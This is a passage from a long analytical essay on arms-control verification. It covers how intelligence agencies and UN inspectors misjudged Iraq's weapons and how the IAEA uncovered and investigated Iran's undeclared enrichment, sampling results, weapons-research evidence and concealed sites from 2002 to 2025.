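The IAEA was right about the nuclear programme, the tubes and the Niger papers. UNMOVIC correctly reported that it had found no weapons, and it was right not to conclude more from the evidence it had, but it had not established that Iraq had none. The American agencies were right about the new missiles.

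*Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the Duelfer report on the regime's aims, concludes that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. It says there was no written plan or group of planners, and that his lieutenants inferred the goal from their long association with him and from occasional remarks. Most of this comes from prisoners who feared prosecution, some of whom blamed colleagues who were dead or had fled. The finding that the weapons were gone is much firmer, because a large search with full access failed to find them.

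### How "unaccounted for" became "exists"

The agencies had very little new information about chemical weapons or Scuds. A later review for the CIA found that they had relied heavily on material from before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions. They did have UNSCOM's list of items that Iraq had failed to account for.

The estimate said that "gaps in Iraqi accounting to UNSCOM suggest" a hidden force of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of the 819 that Iraq imported. Because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, its accounting was bound to have gaps whether or not it had kept anything.

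The same thing happened with anthrax. Powell told the Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres, that UNSCOM estimated it could have made 25,000, and that it had not verifiably accounted for even one teaspoonful. Each statement was defensible, but together they would have left a listener thinking that Iraq still had thousands of litres. Any anthrax Iraq had kept might have decayed, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that the agencies had failed to allow for decay in old stocks. It also suggested that they had assumed production would keep growing whether or not inspectors were there.

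On 14 February 2003, Blix told the Security Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but added that he could not rule out that they did.

The analysts started with the suspicion that Iraq still had weapons. The WMD Commission did not blame them for that, but complained that the suspicion "hardened into a presumption", so that they came to demand proof that Iraq had none. They then read contrary evidence as further deception. One CIA memorandum on the mobile plants said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden", and nobody seems to have considered that UNSCOM had found no such plants because there were none.

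Lord Butler's review similarly found that British analysts had overreacted to their earlier underestimates, and that worst-case guesses had lost their caveats and become the accepted view. The CIA's own study, *Misreading Intentions*, from January 2006, examines how Iraq's behaviour looked from outside. According to beSpacific's *National Security Archive FOIA Request Surfaces WMD Document*, the study blames analysts for not examining that behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". *Time* summarised the study as saying that the CIA believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

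### How much a failed search should change

Bayes' theorem shows how much a search that finds nothing should reduce someone's suspicion. Suppose an official is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a search like UNMOVIC's would find nothing 30% of the time if Iraq had weapons, and would always find nothing if it had none. These numbers are only for illustration.

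New odds = old odds × (chance of finding nothing if there are weapons ÷ chance of finding nothing if there are none) = 9 × (0.3 ÷ 1) = 2.7

Odds of 2.7 to 1 are a probability of 2.7 ÷ 3.7, or 73%. The official should still think that Iraq probably has weapons, so it was not absurd to remain suspicious in March 2003. But the chance that there are none has risen from one in ten to more than one in four, which matters a good deal when deciding whether to go to war over them. An equally good, independent second search would lower the probability of weapons to 45%. A second search would help much less if it was likely to miss the weapons for the same reason as the first, for example because they were buried in a part of the desert where nobody thought to dig.

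The result depends heavily on the assumed 30% chance that inspectors would miss hidden weapons. An official who put that chance at 90% should lower their estimate that Iraq had weapons only from 90% to 89%. Much of the dispute over inspections was about how likely inspectors were to miss weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney argued that "we often learn more as a result of defections" than from inspections, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said much the same in December 2002. Their example was Hussein Kamel's defection, although UNSCOM had exposed the bulk production of biological agents before he left.

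However, a failed search can't be evidence that weapons exist, whatever number is chosen. Finding a weapon would have raised the probability that they exist to 100%, so finding nothing must lower it, if only slightly. The memorandum about fruitless searches broke this rule.

Obstruction works the same way. Saddam was afraid of being killed, and might have kept inspectors out of his palaces whether or not he had weapons. If he would do so 80% of the time in either case, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, and the official should stay at 73%. An official who thinks Saddam would keep them out only 40% of the time if he had no weapons should go up to 84%. The recordings of Saddam's meetings support the first view, but Washington did not have them. In any case, UNMOVIC mostly got prompt access, which should have counted slightly in Iraq's favour.

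Lord Butler's review found no sign that policymakers or intelligence agencies had reassessed their evidence in early 2003, when the inspections kept turning up so little, and it called this surprising. Someone firmly convinced that Iraq had weapons could have reassessed the evidence and still favoured war.

### Why Iraq could not clear itself

Iraq had no banned weapons, and with a foreign army massing on its border, it had every reason to prove this. It could not, only partly because of the missing records.

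Braut-Hegghammer calls the regime's position a cheater's dilemma. Each admission showed that Iraq had lied before, which made its next denial less believable. After Kamel's defection in 1995, Iraq handed over its archive and confessed to programmes that the UN had not suspected. The CIA later concluded that this was a genuine attempt to tell the truth and that major concealment ended that year. But at the time, the admissions "strengthened the West's perception of Iraq as a successful and efficient deceiver", according to a CIA retrospective quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of why threats against Iraq failed.

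Saddam could not rely on his own officials either. In August 1995 he ordered them to cooperate fully, but Braut-Hegghammer points out that they went on behaving as if they had something to hide. Many feared that a disclosure would anger him even if he had authorised it. Others had kept things on earlier orders. Iraq never gave the IAEA the full set of centrifuge documents it had obtained from German engineers. A senior scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, had buried papers and centrifuge parts in his garden, and surrendered them to the Americans only after the invasion. Had inspectors dug them up in February 2003, they would have looked like proof of a live programme, even though the programme had ended in 1991.

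*Sanctions with Inspectors* emphasizes Washington's role more. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will end the punishment, and Iraq's leaders came to believe that it would not. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complains that he has given up his weapons and got "not even a piece of bread" in return. He later told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In October 1998, Congress made overthrowing his government official American policy. A former State Department official recalled that Congress would have "leapt down our throats" if the administration had drastically loosened the sanctions, so even a president who wanted to reward Iraq would have struggled to promise to do so.

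The recordings make this a good explanation of why Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998. It explains 2002 less well, as *Sanctions with Inspectors* admits, because Saddam then let the inspectors back in without any promise of sanctions relief. He more likely did so because he feared an invasion. By that time he had hardly anything left to concede. An official who dealt with the inspectors told Blix over dinner in Baghdad in February 2003 that war was coming and that nothing either of them did would stop it.

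Saddam misjudged the Americans too, thinking the CIA was much better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If so, he may have assumed that Washington already knew he had no weapons, and that the argument about them was a pretext.

### Was verification ignored?

One defence of the inspectors is that they never failed, because the American government had decided on war for other reasons and would have attacked regardless of what they reported. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Bush said in an interview in April 2002, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." That July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told a senior diplomat not to bother arguing about Iraq, because the president had decided. The final ultimatum in March 2003 demanded that Saddam leave the country, which no inspection could have satisfied, and Bush said privately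 that American troops would go in even if he did. The Pentagon had also warned that it could not keep its forces ready through the summer heat, which ruled out the months Blix said he needed for inspections.

Historians disagree about the motive for the invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) sorts them into two schools. One holds that the administration sincerely feared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that Iraq would arm terrorists, and the other that the weapons were a pretext for extending American power. Stieb notes that the first school mostly takes officials at their word and that both work from a small fraction of the records.

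The intelligence agencies' role is also disputed. The WMD Commission found that the analysts believed what they wrote and "were simply wrong", and no analyst told the commission that political pressure had changed a judgement. But an Energy Department analyst conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* argues that the exaggerated estimates would have been an ordinary foreign policy problem if the administration had not been bent on war.

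The defence holds up for nuclear weapons. The IAEA reached the right conclusion and explained it publicly thirteen days before the invasion, but this made no difference to the decision to invade. Which school of historians is right matters little here, because a government that sincerely feared an Iraqi bomb had even more reason to listen to the agency.

The defence is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, because UNMOVIC had reached no conclusion about them that could be ignored. With a few more months, it would have searched more sites and interviewed more scientists, and the suspicion that Iraq still had these weapons would have looked steadily less plausible. But it could not have fully accounted for Iraq's past weapons, because the records were gone. Inspectors had helped to disarm Iraq by the mid-1990s, but for years afterwards they could not tell that they had succeeded.

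Supporters of the war can also argue that Iraq's stocks in 2003 did not matter, because Saddam meant to rearm once sanctions collapsed, and sanctions were close to collapsing by the end of 1999. Inspectors can make rearming hard even though they cannot disprove the intention. UNMOVIC found that once UNSCOM's monitoring system was fully running, Iraq did banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no UN inspectors were in the country.

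## Iran's undeclared enrichment plants, 2002 to 2009

While American analysts were overestimating Iraq's weapons, the IAEA was discovering that it had missed an enrichment programme in Iran. According to the IAEA's report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran had admitted by November of that year that it had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12, and had made small amounts of low-enriched uranium by both methods. It had also admitted separating a little plutonium. Iran had reported none of this work, although its safeguards agreement had been in force throughout.

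Iran had hidden some of the work inside accounts that the agency was checking. Processing always loses some uranium, which sticks to equipment or leaves with the waste, so inspectors expect a state to report losses. In 1998 Iran reported that it had lost 13.1 kg of depleted uranium oxide during fuel research. About 6.9 kg of this had actually gone into a research reactor in Tehran, and chemists had then extracted plutonium from part of it.

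Iran had also imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without telling the agency. In July 2003 laboratory analysis of waste from experiments with this uranium revealed depleted uranium tetrafluoride, which Iran said it had never made. The next month Iran admitted making it, using depleted uranium it had listed as lost.

### How Natanz and Arak became public

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. Jafarzadeh (2002), in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz, disguised as a project to hold back the desert. He described another at Arak for heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. He also named front companies and gave the Tehran address of one,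 "Kala-Electric".

The group was vague about what Natanz was for. It spoke of producing nuclear fuel, but Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel* points out that this could mean something other than enrichment. That December an American research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded from satellite photographs that Natanz was most likely a centrifuge plant. Iran confirmed this in February 2003. It was building a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000.

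Jafarzadeh credited the group's own research and supporters inside Iran. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argued in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) that the exiles were repeating a leak. He cited a December 2002 trade journal report that American analysts had been studying both sites for about a year and had given the IAEA the coordinates about six months earlier, which would have been before the press conference. ElBaradei confirmed the timing.

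Israeli officials told ProPublica in 2025 that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had found Natanz in 2000 and tipped off a dissident group. Powerbase's *Mujahideen-e Khalq*, a wiki page, cites an earlier book in which Israeli officials said they had known about the site for one year before the press conference, rather than two. It also quotes an adviser to Iran's exiled monarchists, who said the information came from "a friendly government". It is fairly clear that some government knew before the dissident group did, but the evidence for which one told the group consists of anonymous officials' claims and second-hand remarks.

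Building Natanz in secret was not clearly illegal, because the old 180-day rule for reporting new plants applied to Iran until February 2003. Iran clearly breached its obligations by using uranium elsewhere without reporting it, above all in a workshop in Tehran.

### The Kalaye Electric workshop

The workshop belonged to the Kalaye Electric Company. It had been identified as a watch factory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran admitted in February 2003 that Kalaye had made centrifuge parts, but said nobody had tested a centrifuge with uranium there or anywhere else in Iran. Iranian officials argued that the IAEA therefore had no right to inspect the workshop, according to a Hudson Institute paper.

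The agency's centrifuge experts did not believe that Iran had developed working centrifuges from computer simulations and published papers, without putting gas through them. No other country had done so. In addition, 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, was missing from two cylinders imported in 1991. Iran blamed leaking valves, but the agency's technical checks did not support this.

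Iran kept inspectors out of the workshop in February. In March it let them see part of it but refused to let them take samples and would not open one building, saying that it was a store and that nobody had the keys. Staff meanwhile dismantled the test equipment, moved it to another company's premises in Tehran, and renovated part of the workshop. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) states that the renovation was meant to prevent inspectors from detecting the use of nuclear material. When Iran finally allowed sampling, between 9 and 12 August, the inspectors could see that the rooms had changed considerably, which Iran explained by saying it was turning a store into a laboratory.

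### How environmental sampling works

An inspector puts on clean gloves, takes a square of cotton cloth from a sealed kit, and wipes a surface where dust collects, such as a ledge or an air duct. The inspector then double-bags the cloth so that it doesn't pick up dust from the inspector's clothes or the last site. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna screens the cloths for radioactivity and sends some of them to specialised laboratories in member states, under code numbers so that the analysts there don't know which country a cloth came from.

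Technicians transfer the dust to a small disc and look for uranium. In one method, they fire a beam of ions at the dust to knock atoms loose, and a mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by weight. In another, they cover the particles with plastic film and put them in a reactor. Neutrons split the uranium-235, and the fragments leave tracks in the film that show which particles to pick out and measure.

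The laboratory reports the proportions of the uranium isotopes in each particle. A grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, but it contains some 13 billion uranium atoms. About 90 million of them are uranium-235 in natural uranium, and about 12 billion in weapons-grade uranium. Measuring the whole cloth at once would obscure this difference. If one grain in a thousand were 90% enriched and the rest natural, the average would be about 0.8% uranium-235, barely above the natural level.

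An enrichment plant normally leaves behind particles of the natural uranium fed into it, the enriched uranium it produces, and the depleted waste. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) reports this pattern in samples taken at Natanz up to August 2009. The particles ranged from 0.37% to 4.4% uranium-235, consistent with Iran's declaration that it was enriching to less than 5%.

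Particles can survive for a long time. Israel bombed an undeclared reactor in Syria in 2007, and samples taken in 2024 at a related location still contained processed natural uranium, according to Arms Control Today (2025). But a particle's age is very hard to measure. Laboratories can date a lump of uranium by measuring how much thorium has built up from the decay of uranium-234 since the lump was last purified, but in a weapons-grade grain of the size above, only a few hundred thorium atoms form each year, and in a low-enriched one about a dozen. Even if inspectors knew a particle's exact age, they would still not know when it reached the building.

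A particle also does not show where the uranium was enriched, how much more there was, or what it was for. In 2019 an Iranian spokesman dismissed a finding of uranium at a Tehran warehouse by saying "Particles can fly anywhere" (Institute for Science and International Security, 2019). That is a poor explanation for a large cluster of processed particles, but dust does travel on shoes, tools and second-hand machinery. In January 2023 samples from Fordow, Iran's later enrichment plant, contained particles enriched to up to 83.7%. Dawn reported that Iran told the agency "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred in the process. The particles proved that some uranium had reached that level, but not that this was deliberate.

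### The highly enriched particles

On 16 September 2003, about five weeks after the sampling at Kalaye, the IAEA gave Iran the laboratory results. Despite the renovation, the samples contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. Samples from the Natanz pilot plant also contained highly enriched particles, and inspectors had taken the first of these samples before Iran brought any uranium into the plant.

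The obvious explanation was that Iran had secretly made highly enriched uranium, but Iran said the particles had come in on centrifuge parts bought abroad. It therefore had to abandon its earlier story that the programme was home-grown and had begun in 1997. Iran now said it had decided on the programme in 1985, received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and obtained about 2,000 components from abroad.

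In October Iran also admitted that it had put uranium into centrifuges at Kalaye. It had used the missing 1.9 kg of gas in tests between 1999 and 2002, running up to 19 machines at once, and had enriched uranium to 1.2%. It insisted that it had never gone higher, which was hard to believe because it had just confessed to months of lying. Earlier in October it had told inspectors that the Kalaye centrifuges had been scrapped, but at the end of the month it showed them the machines.

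The IAEA could test Iran's claim that the highly enriched uranium particles had come from imported parts. If the claim was true, the particles should be on those parts and should match particles from the supplier's own equipment. If Iran had enriched the uranium itself, they should also be on Iranian-made parts that had never touched the imports. The agency got a list of which parts were imported and which were made in Iran, and took samples from all the major ones.

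The IAEA also needed Pakistan's help, because the centrifuge parts had come through the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer. In 2005 Pakistan let the agency sample Pakistani centrifuge components. That September the IAEA reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles. In early 2006 it was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones, according to documents circulated by the United Nations (2006).

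The suspicion that Iran had produced bomb-grade uranium was therefore largely a false positive, and it took two years to correct. From the start, the IAEA had written only of the "possible presence" of undeclared material. It also had something to compare the particles with, which UNSCOM never had for the weapons Iraq blew up without records. The investigation was still useful, because Iran could explain the particles only by revealing its foreign suppliers.

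Spies could have made the same mistake. Mossad veterans told ProPublica that operatives had walked around Natanz in double-soled shoes that collected dust, and that tests of the dust showed Iran enriching well beyond 5%. The IAEA's samples up to 2009 showed no such enrichment there. If the operatives collected the dust in the plant's early years, it may have contained particles from the imported parts.

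### Lavizan-Shian

Renovating Kalaye had not removed the evidence. Iran made more drastic changes at Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran where the defence ministry had run a physics research centre. Satellite photographs published in June 2004 showed that Iran had demolished the buildings and scraped away the ground since August 2003. Iran said the ministry had to return the land to the city after a dispute, and it supplied documents to support this.

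Inspectors visited at the end of June and took soil and plant samples. In November the IAEA reported that the samples showed no sign of nuclear material, but warned that the demolition would have made any such material very difficult to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that no nuclear work took place there. The documents about the land could be genuine even if the ministry had other reasons for wanting the site cleared.

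In January 2006 inspectors sampled vacuum equipment that had gone from the centre to a university in Tehran, and found a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium on it. Iran again blamed contact with imported centrifuge parts, and in 2008 the agency accepted that this was consistent with what it knew. The centre remained under suspicion because evidence linked it to weapons research.

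### The exposure of Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed the plant at a joint press conference, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* recounts. The timing suggests Iran had learned that they were about to expose it. The plant was deep inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. ProPublica reports that American, British and Israeli intelligence had been tracking movements in and out of the mountain.

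Inspectors visited the plant on 26 and 27 October and saw every part of it. They found room for about 3,000 centrifuges, with pipes and mounting pads in place but no centrifuges installed yet. The layout matched detailed information that several governments had given the agency.

The three leaders called the Fordow plant inconsistent with a peaceful programme. It was too small to be much use for making power-station fuel. With the same machines, it would have taken about 17 times as long as the main plant at Natanz to do the same amount of enrichment work. A bomb needs far less of that work than a power station's fuel supply. But Iran described Fordow as a back-up in case somebody bombed Natanz, which could also explain its small size.

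The legal dispute was about when Iran should have declared Fordow. Modified Code 3.1 required Iran to notify the agency as soon as it decided to build a plant. But Iran had announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the older 180-day rule, and it did not apply modified Code 3.1 again until 2016. Iran expected Fordow to start operating in 2011, so its letter declaring the plant was early under the 180-day rule.

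The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule on its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to such arrangements only if both sides agree. By the IAEA's reading, Iran was about two years late even if the dates it gave were right.

Iran said that it chose the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007, after it had dropped the new rule. But satellite images showed construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work on the enrichment plant had begun in 2006. If design work did begin then, Iran broke the rule while it still accepted it. The images could not settle this, because Iran said that the tunnels were originally one of several emergency shelters for government bodies. The agency asked for the original drawings and for access to the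 designers, but by November 2015 it still did not have everything it had requested about the decision to use the site for enrichment.

Iran faced mild consequences for its late notice of Fordow. A Board resolution of November 2009 called the notice "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations (United Nations, 2009), but the Board never formally found Iran in non-compliance over the plant. In March that year, the IAEA's legal adviser had used the same phrase about missing designs for other plants, and thought it difficult to call the omission in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement.

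### Iran's reasons for secrecy

In its letter of October 2003, Iran said it had withheld information partly because it feared more "illegal sanctions" against a nuclear programme to which the NPT entitled it. This fear had some basis. Lewis notes that the Clinton administration succeeded in cutting off foreign help for Iran's uranium conversion plant at Esfahan, and the supplier cancelled the contract in 1997. If Iran expected Washington to pressure its suppliers, it had good reason to buy centrifuge parts quietly.

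The fear of losing suppliers explains Iran's secret purchases better than it explains the false story about the leaking valves, which Iran told after Natanz was public. The IAEA recorded Iran's reason in a footnote but still found that Iran had breached its agreement by concealing material and activities. The agency said it had no evidence so far of a link to a weapons programme. It also said that, after so much concealment, it would need time and the wider access allowed by the Additional Protocol before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful.

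Iran argued that it had kept Fordow secret to protect it from attack. The danger was real, as the bombing of Natanz and Fordow in June 2025 showed, and declaring a plant does tell a potential attacker where to aim. In *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed Elbaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei nonetheless held Iran to its duty to report, and said that its delay had reduced confidence that it was not building other plants in secret. Secrecy had not hidden Fordow's location from the governments most likely to attack, and Iran could have declared the plant and still relied on the mountain to protect it.

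## The inquiry into Iran's past weapons research, 2004 to 2025

A country that has enriched enough uranium for a bomb must still design the weapon, test its parts and fit it to a missile. The IAEA came to suspect that Iran had done such work in a military programme called the AMAD Plan, led by the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran denies that the programme existed.

### Why weapons research is hard to verify

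Weapons research needs little or no uranium, unlike an enrichment plant, which needs a large supply and leaves particles of it behind. Much of the research can take place in ordinary workshops and on computers. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes information that AMAD staff practised with substitute materials to avoid contaminating their workplaces. When the programme stopped in late 2003, they reportedly wrote up all the work, then cleaned or disposed of the equipment and rooms so that little would reveal what the work had been for.

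Much of the equipment also has other uses. Iran said it had developed a type of fast detonator to prevent accidents with explosives, and in 2014 it gave the IAEA a list of five such accidents. The agency found that their dates did not fit Iran's account and that they had nothing to do with the detonators. Iran later listed six more, at least one of which also seemed irrelevant. These explanations were poor, but the agency acknowledged that civilian industry and conventional forces were increasingly using such detonators. When it asked about computer models of explosions, Iran replied that they concerned conventional weapons and that it could not discuss them, an answer that a state with no nuclear weapons programme might well give too.

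The agency's limited legal powers were another difficulty. Safeguards apply to nuclear material, so a laboratory that tests explosives without uranium lies outside their normal scope. The Security Council partly filled this gap in June 2010 by requiring Iran to give the agency access to all the sites, equipment, people and documents it asked for, but Iran did not comply.

### The disputed documents

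In 2005 the United States began showing the IAEA documents that it said came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The agency called them the "alleged studies". The documents described a process for making uranium compounds, tests of explosives, and a project to fit a new payload into Iran's Shahab-3 missile. Iran said the documents were forgeries and, according to the Washington Institute, dismissed the missile evidence as "an animation game". The agency was not allowed to give Iran copies of much of the material, so Iran had to answer accusations based on evidence that it could not fully examine.

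The IAEA judged the uranium process described in the collection to be technically flawed and inferior to what Iran's declared programme already had. A sceptic could take this as a forger's mistake, but military staff working apart from the civilian engineers might also have produced a poor design.

The agency could check some details. In the autumn of 2015 Iran showed inspectors videos of three workshops that appeared in the missile documents, and let them visit the two that were still in business. The inspectors confirmed that these were the workshops described and had the right capabilities. Iran also confirmed much of what the agency had heard about how its military research bodies were organised. These checks ruled out only a crude forgery, because a forger with good spies could have put real workshops and departments into a false story.

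The IAEA trusted the documents mainly because their technical content, names and dates matched information from other governments, from its own work and from Iran itself. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the sources are independent, which American agencies had failed to check in the case of Iraq's mobile laboratories. The IAEA said its sources were independent, but most were secret, so outsiders could not check this.

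### The 2007 estimate and the 2011 annex

In December 2007 the American intelligence agencies published the main conclusions of a new National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by the middle of 2007. By "programme" they meant weapon design and secret work on uranium, not the declared enrichment at Natanz. The estimate undercut officials in Washington who spoke of an active weapons programme, and it also contradicted Iran's claim that it had never had one.

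The IAEA was less sure that everything had stopped. It set out its evidence in an annex to its November report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2011). According to the Washington Institute, the annex describes how Iran brought its work on uranium compounds, explosives and the missile together under the AMAD Plan around the turn of the century. The agency called its information "overall, credible" and thought that some of the work might still be going on. An article published by PBS (2011) objected that the agency itself kept using the word "alleged".

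### Parchin

The annex drew attention to a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Governments had told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran installed a large steel cylinder there for explosives experiments and then put up the building around it. The agency asked to visit in February 2012, but Iran did not let it in for three and a half years.

Satellite pictures from that period showed that workers had shrouded the main building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area. The pictures also showed large amounts of liquid running out of the building.

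The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, visited on 20 September 2015 and found no cylinder, but saw signs of recent refurbishment. Iranian staff wiped the surfaces for samples themselves, which critics thought absurd. The agency replied that it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had kept track of them afterwards.

Iran said that it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories found no trace of explosives or of the chemicals used to make them, which counted against this account. They did find two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to show that nuclear material had been used there. Iran also produced an aerial photograph to dispute the evidence for the cylinder. The agency then obtained new satellite images, which supported the earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in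 the summer of 2000.

The renovation therefore did not make Iran's story believable, but it kept the IAEA from finding out what had happened inside. The agency wrote that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify.

### Closing the file in 2015

The inquiry became tied to the nuclear agreement that Iran signed with six powers in July 2015. On the same day, Iran and the IAEA agreed to settle all the old questions by the end of the year. In December the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards without coordination, including computer modelling between 2005 and 2009. It judged that none of this had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some skills. It had no credible sign of any such work after 2009.

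Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* criticises the agency for merely repeating its evidence from 2011 on most of the twelve issues. The agency conceded that it had learned nothing new in four years on several of them, including purchases and preparations for a nuclear test. Iran had met every deadline in the agreed timetable, but it had not admitted to a weapons programme.

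The Board adopted a resolution closing its consideration of the matter, and the nuclear agreement took effect a month later. The deadline gave Iran little reason to confess, since the file would close whether it did or not. But the agreement brought much wider inspections of Iran's current work, and several governments evidently valued these more than a full account of its past work.

### The nuclear archive

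On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran, cut open the safes inside and took about 55,000 pages of documents and a similar number of computer files. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented part of the haul on television on 30 April. Iran called it a fabrication. The next day a spokesperson for the IAEA (2018) restated the agency's 2015 conclusions.

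The AMAD staff had apparently kept the full records that the agency had heard about. Iran preserved detailed evidence of a programme it denied, whereas Iraq had destroyed the records that could have cleared it.

In January 2019 Israel let a group from Harvard University's Belfer Center examine some of the documents, which Israel had selected. The group reported that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and test one underground, and that the work had got further than outsiders had realised. It also found that the government had ordered most of the programme to stop in late 2003, as the American agencies had said. The order to stop suggests that the documents were not forged, because Israel was campaigning against the nuclear agreement and would have had little reason to invent such an order.

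Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the IAEA now has the whole archive, and that it covers about fifteen major sites besides the four the agency later investigated. They also write that Iran began the Fordow plant under the AMAD Plan to make weapons-grade uranium. That purpose would explain the plant's small size.

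The agency checked photographs it had against commercial satellite images. It located one test site partly from the shape of the mountains in the background, and inspectors later compared the pictures with the buildings and terrain at the site. The agency does not say in its reports where the photographs came from, but Iran says Israel supplied them.

### Four undeclared sites

In November 2024 the Board asked for a full account of any undeclared nuclear material in Iran. The IAEA responded with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), which it sent to member states on 31 May 2025. It covers four places where Iran had removed buildings, soil or containers, in three cases before inspectors first arrived.

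| Site | Iran clears or alters it | Inspectors' first visit | Uranium in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavizan-Shian | December 2003 to March 2004 | June 2004 | None found |
| Varamin | January to May 2004 | September 2020 | Processed natural uranium |
| Turquzabad | July 2018 to February 2019 | February 2019 | Processed natural uranium, and some enriched to as much as 18% |
| Marivan | July 2019 to January 2021 | August 2020 | Depleted uranium |

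At the United Nations in September 2018, Netanyahu said Iran was hiding a nuclear warehouse at a rug-cleaning plant in Turquzabad, Tehran, according to Fortune (2025). The IAEA could not confirm this at first, so it watched the site by satellite without raising it with Iran. From early November it saw people scraping the ground. It questioned Iran about the site in January 2019 and gained access in February.

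After the laboratories found uranium, Iran said that Turquzabad was a scrapyard that might have received old equipment from a declared uranium plant. The agency found that the uranium-rich particles at Turquzabad lacked an important impurity that was common at that plant. Iran then blamed sabotage. Inspectors who had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at the site asked what the cameras had recorded. Iran replied that it had installed them only after Netanyahu's speech, but the agency had found pictures of them from before the speech, including some in the Iranian media. Iran says no such pictures exist.

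In May 2025 Iran gave the agency official papers and two printed emails as evidence of a network of saboteurs. Sabotage was possible, since the raid on the archive had proved that Iran's enemies had agents in Tehran. But some of the particles had the same unusual mix of isotopes as uranium from a government laboratory in Tehran. A saboteur would have needed uranium from the same source, and would have had to plant it three years before inspectors took the samples that revealed the match. Iran says the agency had not told it about the match, while the agency says it had, but only recently, and that Iran might need more time to reply.

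The IAEA concluded that from 2009 to 2018 Iran stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad. It thinks Iran dismantled some of the containers there and may have taken others away intact, but it does not know where their contents went and cannot explain the enriched particles.

The agency judged that Varamin, a site near Tehran, was a small undeclared plant that processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003. This was a significant correction, because in 2015 the agency had reported no sign of such work beyond what Iran had already admitted. When Iran closed the plant, staff sorted its contents into thirteen containers, five of which they classed as essential. The agency believes the containers ended up at Turquzabad, partly because of similarities between samples from the two sites.

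Iran said the plant had made sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical, but the samples and satellite images did not support this. The Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA (2025), in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, answered that failing to find the chemical did not prove that the plant had never made it. That is true, but it does not explain the uranium.

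In 2011 the IAEA said a large explosives experiment had taken place "in the region of" Marivan, a town in western Iran. By 2015 it had learned that Marivan was the name of the test site. The site is near Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres from the town. Buildings there began to come down in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. Iran later attributed this to people scavenging for scrap metal.

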